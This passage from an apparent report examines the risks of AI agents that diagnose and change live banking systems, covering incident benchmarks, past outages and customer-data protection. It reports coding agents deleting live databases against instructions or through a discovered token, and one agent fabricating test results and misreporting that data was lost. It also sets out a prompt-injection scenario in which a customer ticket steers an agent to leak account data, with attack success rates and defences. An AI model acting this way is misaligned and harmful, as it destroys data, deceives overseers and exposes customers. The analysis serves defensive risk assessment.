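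Real incidents would be harder than the cases tested by Bi and colleagues, who left out cases with no visible evidence of the fault, cases where the system was behaving oddly before the fault, and most cases with several faults. They also gave full credit for naming the right component, which is easier than explaining the failure and usually doesn't tell an engineer enough to choose a repair. Zhao and colleagues cite another test, OpenRCA 2.0, in which agents named the correct service 76.0% of the time, traced a verified path from cause to symptom 61.5% of the time, and found the complete set of causes only 20.7% of the time.

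### Only two of 22 published systems could make changes

SRE-Marathon and SREGym gave agents more authority than most published systems have had. Of the 22 systems that Zhao and colleagues audited, 14 advise, six investigate, and two, Nissist and STRATUS, act within limits. None acts subject to approval, although BNY's patching agent does.

Nissist follows written troubleshooting guides, carrying out the steps its software supports and passing the rest to an engineer. Its makers tested it with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents, but didn't analyse what happens when an action has to be undone. STRATUS, which is one of the agents in SREGym and shares several authors with it, repairs test systems and reverses changes that make things worse. Its safety guarantee assumes that nothing else is changing the system while it works, that undoing a change restores the earlier state, and that the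 risk of each action has a known limit. The first two assumptions would often fail in a bank, where several engineers may be working on the same outage and a sent payment can't simply be taken back.

Neither system has evidence from a controlled comparison in live use, the highest of Zhao and colleagues' evidence grades. Such evidence does exist for Narya, an older system that predicts failures in cloud machines and picks from a small set of preventive actions, without using a language model. Its makers were able to measure the results in production over fifteen months because it had so few actions to choose from. Bilal and colleagues reached much the same view in their own survey, finding that the evidence is fairly strong for reading and diagnosis but gets weaker as agents move towards making changes.

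### What the tests leave out for a bank

Apart from Commonwealth Bank's network test, which used one real fault from the bank itself, none of these tests used a financial firm's own incidents. One of Bi and colleagues' collections includes a bank system, but its faults were artificial, and they give no separate score for it. Codex scored 65.5% on the 14 cases from that collection, which also covers other industries. China Construction Bank helped organise another collection, but the cases in it come from a demonstration web shop.

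The demonstration applications run on Kubernetes, software that automatically starts, stops and replaces copies of small programs, so a restart or rollback is quick and affects little else. Many banks, however, keep their ledgers on mainframes, large central computers whose programs may be decades old and serve many products at once. An agent there would probably have fewer traces to read and fewer safe actions to choose from.

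Payments also often move in batches. An overnight run processes a file of salaries or bills as a fixed sequence of jobs. If one job fails halfway, somebody has to check which payments have already gone out before restarting it, because restarting from the wrong place could pay people twice. The repair checks in SRE-Marathon test whether the fault's symptoms have gone, so a batch that paid everyone twice could still pass. Tian and colleagues also included a faulty change in their catalogue only if it caused a restart or a steady stream of errors, so a release that credited the wrong accounts while reporting success would have been left out.

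Failures at outside suppliers, which British banks blamed for many of their outages, are another gap in the testing. Bi and colleagues excluded cases where the records lacked the failing component or its data, as a bank's records often do when a supplier fails. In such cases, the right response may be to report that the evidence is insufficient and call the supplier. Zhao and colleagues argue that tests should count such an escalation as correct.

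Simulated customers' data can go to any model provider, but a bank may have to keep its logs in-house and run a smaller model on its own computers. *TriCalRAG* (Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary, 2026) tested two such models on short extracts from system logs, half of them abnormal. The better one averaged 0.644 on F1, a measure that combines the share of alarms that are genuine with the share of real problems caught. That is lower than the 0.667 it would have scored by labelling every extract abnormal. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better, but a bank shouldn't assume that a model it can run itself will match the results of Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol.

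Rare, severe events are the hardest to test for. In SRE-Marathon's main comparison, no agent attempted a forbidden operation in any of the 54 runs that used a language model. Even if the runs were independent and equally likely to produce such an attempt, an agent that made one in every 18 runs on average would still have about a 5% chance of making none in 54. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, a bank would need about 3,000 runs without an attempt, on systems that resemble its own.

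## What can go wrong when an agent can change live banking systems?

Financial firms lost large sums to faulty software changes long before language models had access to live systems. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes after a technician failed to update one server during a routine software release.

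### The missed server at Knight Capital

Knight's order router took in customers' orders and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had filled each one. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the router still contained a feature called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop sending orders once a customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and didn't retest Power Peg. If anything switched Power Peg on after that, it would no longer stop sending orders.

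In 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused its on-off setting. Technicians installed the code over several days, a few servers at a time, and one technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work. On 1 August, seven servers handled the orders correctly, but on the eighth the setting switched on Power Peg, which turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

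Knight could have caught the mistake before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff didn't usually read such messages, and nobody acted on these in time. An agent with only read access might well have noticed them.

Once the losses began, the engineers made them worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. A rollback is normally the safe choice, but this one restored the older, dangerous version and activated Power Peg on those servers too.

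Knight also had no automatic way to stop the orders. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block orders. The SEC concluded that a written rule requiring a simple double-check of the release could have prevented the event. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, which was small compared with the trading loss.

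The British bank TSB had a longer failure, which began in April 2018 when it moved its customers to a new IT platform. The data arrived intact, but the platform failed immediately. The problems affected every branch and many of the bank's 5.2 million customers, and service didn't return to normal until December. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England, and the bank paid customers £32.7 million in redress. Finextra puts the total cost of repairs and compensation at £366 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority also fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 (*Final Notice*, 2023).

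### Acting on the wrong diagnosis

Suppose the bank in the payment incident, where a new release leaked memory, lets its agent act within limits. The fraud check is producing the most alerts. If the agent concludes that the fraud check is at fault, it might restart it, which could hold up every payment for a minute or two, or route payments around it, which would let them through unchecked. The leak continues either way, and the next measurements are harder to interpret because they show the effects of two problems.

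Amazon's shopping site had a milder version of this failure, in which a person made the change. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four severe incidents in one week, including one that locked customers out of the checkout for six hours. The Financial Times saw an internal document that named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer series of incidents, and reported that someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss those incidents.

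Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed its own systems for letting the engineering team's error spread further than it should have.

Even by Amazon's account, the tool gave bad advice and the engineer didn't catch it. An agent with write access could have acted on the same wiki page directly. Banks have many old repair procedures, and an agent that faithfully follows an outdated one may do the wrong thing, a problem that improving the model would not fix.

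### The right repair in the wrong place

An agent can also find the right cause and then change the wrong system. A bank runs several copies of its payment service, a live one for customers and others for testing, and their names may differ by a single word. Suppose the agent starts to rehearse the rollback on a test copy by clearing the test database. If its login also works on the live copy, one wrong name in the command would delete real payment records.

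In a similar case on 24 April 2026, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. The deletion took a single call lasting nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS's customers lost reservations, and some couldn't find the records of people arriving to collect their cars. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's AI incident entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

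Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reprints the explanation the agent generated when the company's engineers questioned it. According to that explanation, the agent was trying to fix a mismatch in login details and guessed that the deletion would affect only the test copy. That is plausible, but a model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted.

Abdelwahab explained on the blog of Railway, the hosting supplier, that the agent found a long-lived access token on disk and used it to call an old interface. That interface deleted data immediately, while a deletion through Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours. Railway recovered the database and has since given the interface the same 48-hour delay.

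An earlier case shows that instructions may not prevent this. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was testing a coding agent from Replit. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, reported that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. It had received repeated instructions not to make changes. Afterwards it told Lemkin that it had destroyed months of work "in seconds", according to TechTarget's *3 enterprise AI horror stories for CISOs from 2025* (2025). In a reply reproduced by NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said that the company had begun to separate test databases from live ones automatically, a safeguard that does not depend on the agent following instructions.

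The same problem has occurred with a much newer model. In July 2026, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test one and destroyed a database (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, in Russian). Backups restored only part of the data.

### A repair that destroys the evidence

Restarting the leaking payment service would erase its memory, including evidence of which objects the new version was failing to discard. Engineers may then take much longer to find the bug, and the leak will return in the meantime. The restart might also erase the only record of payments in progress, leaving the bank unsure which customers it has paid.

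An experienced engineer saves a copy of the memory before restarting a service. An agent can do the same if its procedure includes that step, but a test that checks only whether the service is healthy again gives it no reason to do so.

An agent's reports may also mislead the people investigating an incident. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* entry records that Lemkin's agent reportedly produced fabricated test results and fake data. According to Particle.news' *Replit CEO Apologizes and Rolls Out Guardrails After AI Deleted Production Database*, the agent also told him that the deletion was irreversible, but Replit's rollback function then restored all the records. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that he could still recover.

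Losing the records of an agent's activity can cause problems for a bank even after an outage ends, because an auditor may need to establish months later what the agent did and which payments it affected. Some US banks now keep these records out of their agents' reach, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026).

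### Retries that spread the fault

The app's retries in the payment incident can multiply the load on the payment service. If each attempt fails with probability $f$, independently of the others, and the app retries up to $r$ times, the average number of attempts per payment is

$$1+f+f^2+\dots+f^r$$

With up to five retries and a 10% failure rate, the app makes an average of about 1.1 attempts per payment. At a 90% failure rate it makes about 4.7, so the load more than quadruples when the service is least able to handle it. Retries in different layers also multiply. If every attempt fails, the app calls the payment service six times. If the payment service also tries each of its calls to the ledger six times, the ledger receives 36 requests for one payment.

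An agent can add another layer of retries. If it replays a batch of failed payments once under the same retry rules, the ledger receives 72 requests for each payment. The agent may also restart the service, see it fail again under the backlog, and restart it again. Each restart interrupts the payments in progress, which the app then resends.

Payment systems usually guard against duplicate payments by giving each payment a unique reference and rejecting a second request with the same one. This protection fails if the agent resubmits the failed payments with new references. Knight's router kept sending orders because of a similar gap. Another part of the firm's software had detected that the customers' orders had been filled, but that information never reached the router.

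### One agent that writes, tests and approves

The agent might decide to fix the memory leak itself instead of rolling back. It writes a patch that discards objects from memory sooner, writes and runs a test, approves the result and releases the patch. Suppose it has wrongly assumed that it can safely discard the records of payments awaiting confirmation. The patch still passes, because the test checks only that memory use stays level. The service now looks healthy while it loses track of customers' payments.

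The test misses the mistake because it relies on the same wrong assumption as the patch. A second engineer might have asked what those objects were for. Segregation of duties exists partly to prompt such questions, and giving one agent all three permissions removes that separation without anyone having decided to remove it.

The best-known outage linked to a missing second approval happened at AWS in December 2025. The Decoder, relaying the Financial Times, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro work on a problem and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A service that customers use to track their cloud spending was down for 13 hours. According to the Financial Times text copied on Hacker News, employees said that the company's AI tools had the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval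 that is normally required.

Amazon rejected the story. It attributed the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and no customers contacted the company about it. Amazon also denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS.

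Both accounts of the December outage could be true. The access settings made the deletion possible, and the newspaper's sources described why it happened. Amazon's statement doesn't address Kiro's choice of action. Amazon added mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which suggests it also saw the lack of review by a second person as a weakness.

### Has an agent caused an accident at a bank?

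There seems to be no published case of an agent bringing down a live system at a bank, insurer or broker. This is only weak evidence of safety, because financial firms have given few agents the authority to change live systems, and a bank that had such an accident might describe it only as a software fault.

The closest published account concerns identity checks for a consumer-credit product. In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) describe agents they helped deploy, which cut the work from several days to less than a day in about 80% of cases. An outdated policy remained among the documents the agents consulted, so they repeatedly demanded extra checks from customers who no longer needed them. The agents' accounts also had far more permissions than any single task required, and the logs of their tool calls couldn't be matched to individual customers'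 cases. Internal audit, rather than security testing, uncovered the outdated policy and the gap in the logs. The harm was modest, but the unnecessary checks had the same cause as the bad advice at Amazon.

In 2026 tests, AI developers' agents accessed external systems without authorisation. Anonymous sources told Reuters in November that no such incident had affected a bank, according to Business Standard, but they could speak only about incidents they knew of.

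Ordinary software releases still cause serious outages. On 16 November 2026, JPMorgan Chase had an hours-long outage that delayed transactions with customers of other large banks. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* cites an FBI official who traced it to a software release earlier that day. Business Standard's *What we know about the online banking disruption affecting US customers* reports that the bank blamed a bug and said the outage was unrelated to anything else.

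AI may be making such failures more likely even when no agent makes the changes. Security specialists quoted by Vicens and Anand (2026), in *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages*, linked recent outages in several industries to hurried patching of flaws that AI had helped to find. One of them said that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours and without full testing. US officials said there was no sign that the outages were related, and the head of the main US bank regulator called JPMorgan's "an isolated incident". The specialists' explanation is therefore unproven for JPMorgan's outage, but it describes a real danger in using agents to clear a backlog of patches. A bank that releases patches faster than it can test them reduces the risk of an attack but increases the risk of an outage.

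### People cause these accidents too

People made the mistakes at Knight and TSB, and Amazon defends Kiro by saying that people were at fault there too. Human engineers also confuse test and live systems. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million.

The published accidents don't show that agents make such mistakes more often than engineers do. Nobody has published how many changes agents made without trouble over the same period, and a deletion gets far more attention than a successful restart. The stronger argument for treating agents differently is about what happens after a mistake.

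| Case | Who or what made the change | How fast the damage occurred | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Technicians | Over about 45 minutes | Knight took a loss of over $460 million |
| TSB, 2018 | Staff and a supplier | As soon as the new platform went live | Eight months to normal service |
| Replit, 2025 | An agent | Seconds, by the agent's own account | Rollback restored the records |
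| AWS, 2025 | An agent, according to the Financial Times | Not reported | Outage of 13 hours |
| PocketOS, 2026 | An agent | Nine seconds | Outage of 30 hours; the supplier recovered the data |

In the PocketOS case, the agent's speed mattered more before the deletion command than in sending it, which an engineer could have done just as quickly. A person would probably have needed a while to find the token and work out how to use the old interface, and might have had second thoughts or asked a colleague. An agent can go from a guess to a deletion in one turn of its loop, and can keep going at that pace. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an alleged case on a developer's own computer, at a rate of more than 460 files a second.

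Nobody can step in at that speed. An on-call engineer at Commonwealth Bank needs 20 to 30 minutes to reach the right screen, which would cost $200 million to $300 million at Knight's rate of loss. Knight's losses did not involve an AI agent, though, so the same risk applies to any automatic system that can act faster than its supervisors.

The number of actions makes a clearer difference. An agent that makes half as many mistakes per change as an engineer, but ten times as many changes, makes five times as many mistakes in total. Its mistakes are also more likely to coincide. Suppose a bank has 20 services, each with its own engineer, and each engineer has a 1% chance of misreading a repair procedure on a given day. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that two or more engineers make one on the same day is about 1.7%, and the chance that all 20 do is practically zero.

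Suppose 20 copies of one agent replace the engineers and all read the same outdated page. In the extreme case where they all succeed or fail together, the average number of mistakes stays the same, but there is a 1% chance each day that all 20 services go wrong at once. Real copies would vary somewhat because a model's output is partly random. Even so, a bank that can cope with one broken service may have no plan for 20. One advantage of shared errors is that correcting the page corrects every copy, whereas 20 engineers would each have to learn of the change.

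The objection is largely right about reversibility. Whether a bank can undo a change depends mainly on the system, not on whether a person or an agent made the change. Railway's 48-hour delay protects its customers from mistakes by engineers as well as by agents. A bank can delay deletions in a similar way, and it can keep the previous version of its software ready, provided that somebody has checked that version is safe to run. But it can't add such a delay to a payment that the customer expects to arrive within seconds. If an agent sends the same salaries twice, the bank may therefore have to ask thousands of people to return the money, even if it can reverse every change the agent made to the software.

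## What can go wrong when an agent can read customer data?

An agent that can investigate a bank's systems can usually read about the bank's customers too, because much of the evidence engineers use to diagnose faults contains customer data. For example, when a payment service has a memory leak, a careful engineer saves a copy of its memory before restarting it. That copy contains the payments the service was processing at that moment, with names, account numbers and perhaps the session keys that keep customers logged in to the app.

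Other sources also expose customer data, though to a lesser degree. An agent may come across account numbers in payment logs, and complaint tickets contain whatever the customer typed, perhaps including the illness that makes a payment urgent. Diagnosing a fault sometimes requires querying a customer database. If an engineer suspects that payments fail only from joint accounts, a person or an agent has to look at some accounts to find out.

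Letting an agent read logs that contain customer data can improve confidentiality. Suppose the agent searches 5,000 log lines and reports only that payments began to fail after the latest release. The engineer then doesn't need to open the logs, so fewer people see customers' details. The bank loses this benefit if the agent passes those details on.

### Leaks that need no attacker

The simplest way for an agent to leak customer data is to quote too much of it. For example, an engineer might ask for evidence about an incident, and the agent might paste log lines containing account numbers into the ticket. Contractors who aren't allowed to query the payments database could then read those numbers in the ticket.

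OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often models made errors of this kind in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and project-management tools. OpenAI deliberately made the tests hard, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-6 Astra had a data exfiltration rate of 4.3%, compared with 14.1% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Giving the models a policy on when to ask for approval cut Sol's rate to 8.8% but left Astra's about the same, at 4.5%.

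The tests were so hard that these rates don't show how often an agent would leak data in ordinary work. Comparing leaks with other errors is more useful. Astra took no destructive actions in the same tests, which suggests that a model that has learned to avoid such actions may still leak data.

An outside company often runs an agent's model, sometimes in another country, so the customer data the agent reads leaves the bank even if the agent tells nobody else about it. Guda and colleagues found that customer data could leave through their agents in ways it couldn't through the older rule-based system, and that the connection to the model was the hardest of these to control. One broad log search can send out thousands of customers' records without anyone at the bank deciding to share them. A contract can forbid the supplier to keep the data or train models on it, but the bank has limited means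 of checking that the supplier complies.

Access rules normally govern one source at a time, so an agent can also combine records to work out something that none of them contains. Suppose a payment log identifies customers only by reference number and shows that one of them regularly pays a cancer clinic. A complaint ticket gives the same reference number with a name. An agent that may read both can link a named person to a probable illness. Engineers could make the same link, but most would have to look for it deliberately, while an agent routinely joins records when it traces a fault.

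Inferences about suspected money laundering are especially dangerous for a bank. American and British law restrict what a bank may disclose about its reports of such suspicions, and telling the customer can be a crime. An agent investigating a slow payment might find it in a queue that holds only payments from customers the bank has reported. If the agent's reply names the queue as the cause of the delay, the customer could infer that they have been reported. According to National Law Review, the OCC's framework for US bank examiners lists inference among AI's privacy risks, and CNA reports that examiners already ask banks about it.

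The agent's own records can become another store of personal data. To check the agent's work, a bank needs a record of what it read. If that record includes the full results of every search, it brings together logs, tickets and database extracts that the bank had kept apart. The bank may also keep the record longer than the sources, so data from a payment log deleted after 90 days could remain in it for years. Some agents also have a memory of notes carried over from one incident to the next, which could bring a customer's details into an unrelated investigation months later.

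Guda and colleagues' design reduces this problem by recording a hash of each tool's input and output. A hash is a short fingerprint that lets an auditor confirm that a document is the one the agent handled, so the record doesn't need to contain the document itself. The hash is of little use once the bank has deleted the original.

### How a customer's message can become an instruction

A language model receives its task and the material it reads as one stream of text. Nothing in its design guarantees that it will treat a sentence from an engineer as an instruction and a sentence from a log as information. Developers train models to give priority to the people they work for, but training only makes this behavior more likely. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed by sending the command and the customer's input separately. Current language models have no equally reliable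 way to separate instructions from information.

Prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker places text in material that an agent will read, and the agent treats the text as an instruction. The attacker does not need access to the agent itself. This matters in operations because outsiders write much of what a bank's systems contain. Customers write the tickets, and the references they attach to payments may end up in the logs.

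In the payment incident, the agent might read recent tickets to find out when payments began to fail. Suppose it can also reply to customers that the bank is working on the problem. An attacker with an ordinary account submits a complaint containing text meant to make the agent include other customers' failed payments in its reply. If the attack works, the agent searches the payment log and answers the ticket. It has permission to do both, and each step looks like normal work. The attacker receives strangers' names and account numbers without stealing a password.

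This theft is possible only if the agent can read private data, read text that an outsider can write, and send data out. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta". A bank can rarely keep outsiders' text away from an agent, since even the bank's logs contain some, so it has to limit the agent's access to private data or its ability to send data out. Blocking outgoing data prevents theft but not sabotage, because injected text could still lead an agent with write access to restart the wrong service.

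The engineer may see no sign of the attack. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that people mostly read an agent's final answer, not the long record of its tool calls. In most of their tests, they counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave no hint of it in its final answer.

### How often attacks succeed

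AgentDojo, an early and widely used test from 2024, includes a simulated bank. The agent performs tasks such as paying a bill, while text planted in a file or a transaction is meant to redirect the money. The planted texts were fixed in advance, and *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that such attacks no longer worked on the newest models by mid-2025. But later in 2025, other researchers adapted their attacks to each of twelve defences and raised the success rate from nearly zero to over 90%.

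In March and April 2025, Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran a public competition with $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their own rules. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. Attempts to obtain confidential information succeeded 29.8% of the time when the attacker planted text in material the agent read, compared with 7.8% when the attacker addressed the agent directly. Newer models have since replaced all 22, but a bank that tests its agent only through the chat window may still miss the more successful kind of attack.

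Dziemian and colleagues describe a later competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 newer models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. A real attacker would know less, so the researchers treat these rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. A bank that uses another company's model to check its agent may therefore get less independence than it expects.

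Gray Swan repeated the competition several times up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Developers now use the collected attacks to test new models. The table combines OpenAI's own figures with figures from Anthropic, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Each figure is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

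| Model | Anthropic's figures, July 2026 | OpenAI's figures, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not yet released | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol has a different figure in each column, so the two companies' tests must have differed. The table therefore can't show how much safer Opus 5 is than Astra, but within each column the newer model did much better than the older one from the same company.

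On a single attempt, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If every attempt had that chance independently, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be

$$1-(1-0.002)^{15}\approx 3\%$$

The reported figure is lower, at 2.0%, which suggests that failures are concentrated in a few weak scenarios. That helps an attacker, who can keep using a scenario that works.

Both companies also tested their own models on attacks that had worked before. The organisers share such attacks with the developers, who could have trained their models to resist them, so new attacks may succeed more often. Kurakin and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, agree that attacks written by people now rarely succeed against the most resistant models. But as their automated attacker became more capable, its attacks succeeded more often against every model they tested. These were four versions of Gemini, without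 Google's additional protections, and several models whose weights anyone can download.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of all possible ones, the true failure rate could still be about 2%. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved.

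### Attacks through logs and configuration files

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested the case closest to the payment incident, an agent that reads cloud logs and runs commands to fix faults. It planted 32 attacks in the logs and tried them on eight models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the planted commands, while Llama 3.3 70B ran them 86.2% of the time. Telling the models not to carry out any fixes cut the rate to zero for most of them, but Llama still ran the commands 30.0% of the time.

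In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted attacks in files, settings and terminal output during 40 tasks that included debugging and deployment. The attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average across 19 models, ranging from 3.2% to 41.9%. Many of the models were small or old, so the average overstates the risk for a bank using a leading model. No model explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs, so a bank can't rely on an agent to stop and raise the alarm.

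A bank can run Llama 3.3 on its own computers. Kurakin and colleagues likewise found remarkably low resistance in Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two much newer models that anyone can download. Running a model in-house keeps customer data away from an outside supplier, but at present it may make the bank's agent easier to manipulate.

### Filters and warnings

The simplest defence is to warn the model in its instructions that the material it reads may contain attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested such warnings on cases chosen because attacks often succeeded in them. The warnings cut the attacks' success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, but some models also became worse at their tasks. With separate filters, which scan text for attacks before the agent acts on it, the rate was about 44%.

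Filters seem to be particularly poor at detecting attacks in logs. When Shah tested the big cloud companies' filters on his 32 attacks, Microsoft's caught one and Google's caught none, although both detected them when the texts appeared alone. Anthropic's safeguards for its browser agent worked better, reducing the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. These measures are worth having, but a determined attacker could still get past any of them.

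### Masking and tokenising data

Masking removes a customer's details before they reach the model. Tokenising replaces them with stand-ins. An account number might become "customer 17" throughout the incident, for example. The agent can then follow one customer's payment through several systems, and only the bank holds the list that links the stand-ins to real people.

If the bank uses plain hashes as stand-ins for account numbers, anyone who obtains the hashes can recover the numbers. A British account number has eight digits, so an ordinary computer can hash all 100 million possibilities and look up the matches. Random stand-ins don't have this weakness because they aren't computed from the account numbers.

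In Guda and colleagues' system for identity checks, one program extracts only the required fields from each document, and a second removes or tokenises personal details before anything reaches the model. But the agent then sees only what the designers anticipated, so unusual cases go to a person. An operations agent would encounter unusual cases more often. For example, a payment may be failing because of an accent in the customer's name or a missing digit in an account number, and masking those details can hide the cause.

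Masking also misses some identifiers, especially in free text. If a program catches 99% of the identifiers in 5,000 log lines with one identifier each, 50 still get through. The remaining data may also identify people, since someone who knows about a payment can sometimes recognize the customer from its exact amount and time. If masking replaces a name with the same stand-in across systems, the agent can still join that person's records and draw inferences from them.

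Masking limits what an attacker can steal through prompt injection, but it does not stop the injection itself. Guda and colleagues warn that a crafted value in one of the extracted fields can still reach their model. Their procedure removes free text, which leaves less room for an attack, but a bank that did the same to its tickets would lose the customer's description of the problem.

### Separating reading from acting

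*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that assumes injected text will sometimes fool a model and limits what can happen as a result. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model reads the untrusted material, but it has no tools and can only return values to the program. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks every tool call against the firm's rules.

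Suppose an engineer asks when payments began to fail. The planning model writes a program that fetches the morning's tickets, extracts a time from each and reports the earliest. The reading model sees the attacker's ticket, but the ticket can at most make it return a wrong time. The ticket can't trigger a search of the payment log, because the program has no such step. A rule could also keep any value from the log out of replies to customers.

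In AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with these guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The gap is modest, but it would probably be wider in operations. Most of AgentDojo's tasks have steps that can be planned in advance, whereas an engineer diagnosing a fault chooses each search after seeing the result of the last one. If the planning model reads those results to revise its program, it is exposed to the injected text again. A fixed program may still suffice for some incidents, because in tests by Bi and colleagues a strong model diagnosed faults almost as well from evidence that a program had selected as it did with free access.

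The bank also has to write CaMeL's rules and keep them up to date, and a rule that is too loose lets data out. False values remain a danger, because a wrong time in the attacker's ticket could shift suspicion to an earlier release, and an engineer who trusted the agent might then roll back the wrong release.

### Blocking the ways out

A bank can also let an agent read private data and outsiders' text but block it from sending data out. Banning internet access is a start, but data can leave in less obvious ways. A reply to a ticket reaches the customer, and an error report may go to a software supplier. A link in the agent's answer can contain data in its address, which leaks if the engineer's screen loads the link automatically.

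The agent in the payment incident doesn't need to write to customers. It could give the time of the fault to a separate program that sends them an approved message, though the replies would be less helpful. Without internet access, an agent also can't check a supplier's status page or look up an unfamiliar error message, which matters because so many British banking outages begin with suppliers. The bank can let it reach a short list of sites, but each one is another possible way for customer data to leak.

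Such a block can't cover the connection to an outside model, because the agent can't work without it. Blocking also doesn't prevent disclosure inside the bank, such as account numbers in a widely read ticket. But it doesn't depend on recognising an attack, because an agent with no means of sending data to the attacker can't do so, however cleverly the attacker's message is written.

### Duties of confidentiality

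In the United States, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act requires financial institutions to keep customers' information secure and confidential. Regulators apply this to banks through guidelines that call for a written security programme, protection against unauthorised access, and contracts that require suppliers to protect the data too. Other lenders, such as car-loan companies, come under the Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule, which sets more specific requirements, including encryption and limits on each user's access.

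The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. A firm may use such data only for stated purposes and compatible ones. It must limit the data to what those purposes require, keep it no longer than necessary, and secure it. Letting an agent read every log in case it proves useful would be hard to reconcile with those limits. The limit on storage time also applies to the agent's own records and memory, and a customer who asks for a copy of their data may be entitled to the information about them in those records.

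A model supplier that handles data on the bank's behalf needs a contract that restricts it to the bank's instructions. If the model runs outside the European Economic Area, the transfer also needs a legal basis. Guda and colleagues argue that redaction takes the supplier outside these obligations because the data it receives is no longer personal. Whether this is right depends on what information is left after redaction. Tokenised records are still personal data for the bank, which holds the list of real names. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2025 that they may not be personal data for a recipient with no realistic means of identifying anyone. But a supplier that receives exact amounts, times and the text of complaints may well be able to identify customers.

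Under the UK GDPR and the Data Protection Act 2018, British law remains close to the EU's but has its own rules on transfers abroad. Since *Tournier v National Provincial* in 1924, English courts have also recognised that a bank owes its customers a contractual duty of confidence. That duty covers what a bank learns about its customers, so an account number remains confidential even when it is logged to help an engineer.

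Under the EU and UK versions of the GDPR, a firm normally has 72 hours after learning of a data breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the affected customers if the risk to them is high. US banking guidance requires banks to notify customers when their sensitive information has been misused or when misuse is reasonably possible. To decide whom to tell, a bank has to know which customers' records the agent read and where it sent them. If the bank recorded only that the agent had searched the payment log, it may have to assume that the leak affected every customer in the log.

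## Which rules and supervisors govern these deployments?

Duties of confidentiality still apply when a bank gives the work to an agent, although lawmakers wrote them with people and ordinary software in mind. The same is true of nearly all the binding rules on running and changing a bank's systems. Most of what supervisors have written specifically about AI agents is guidance.

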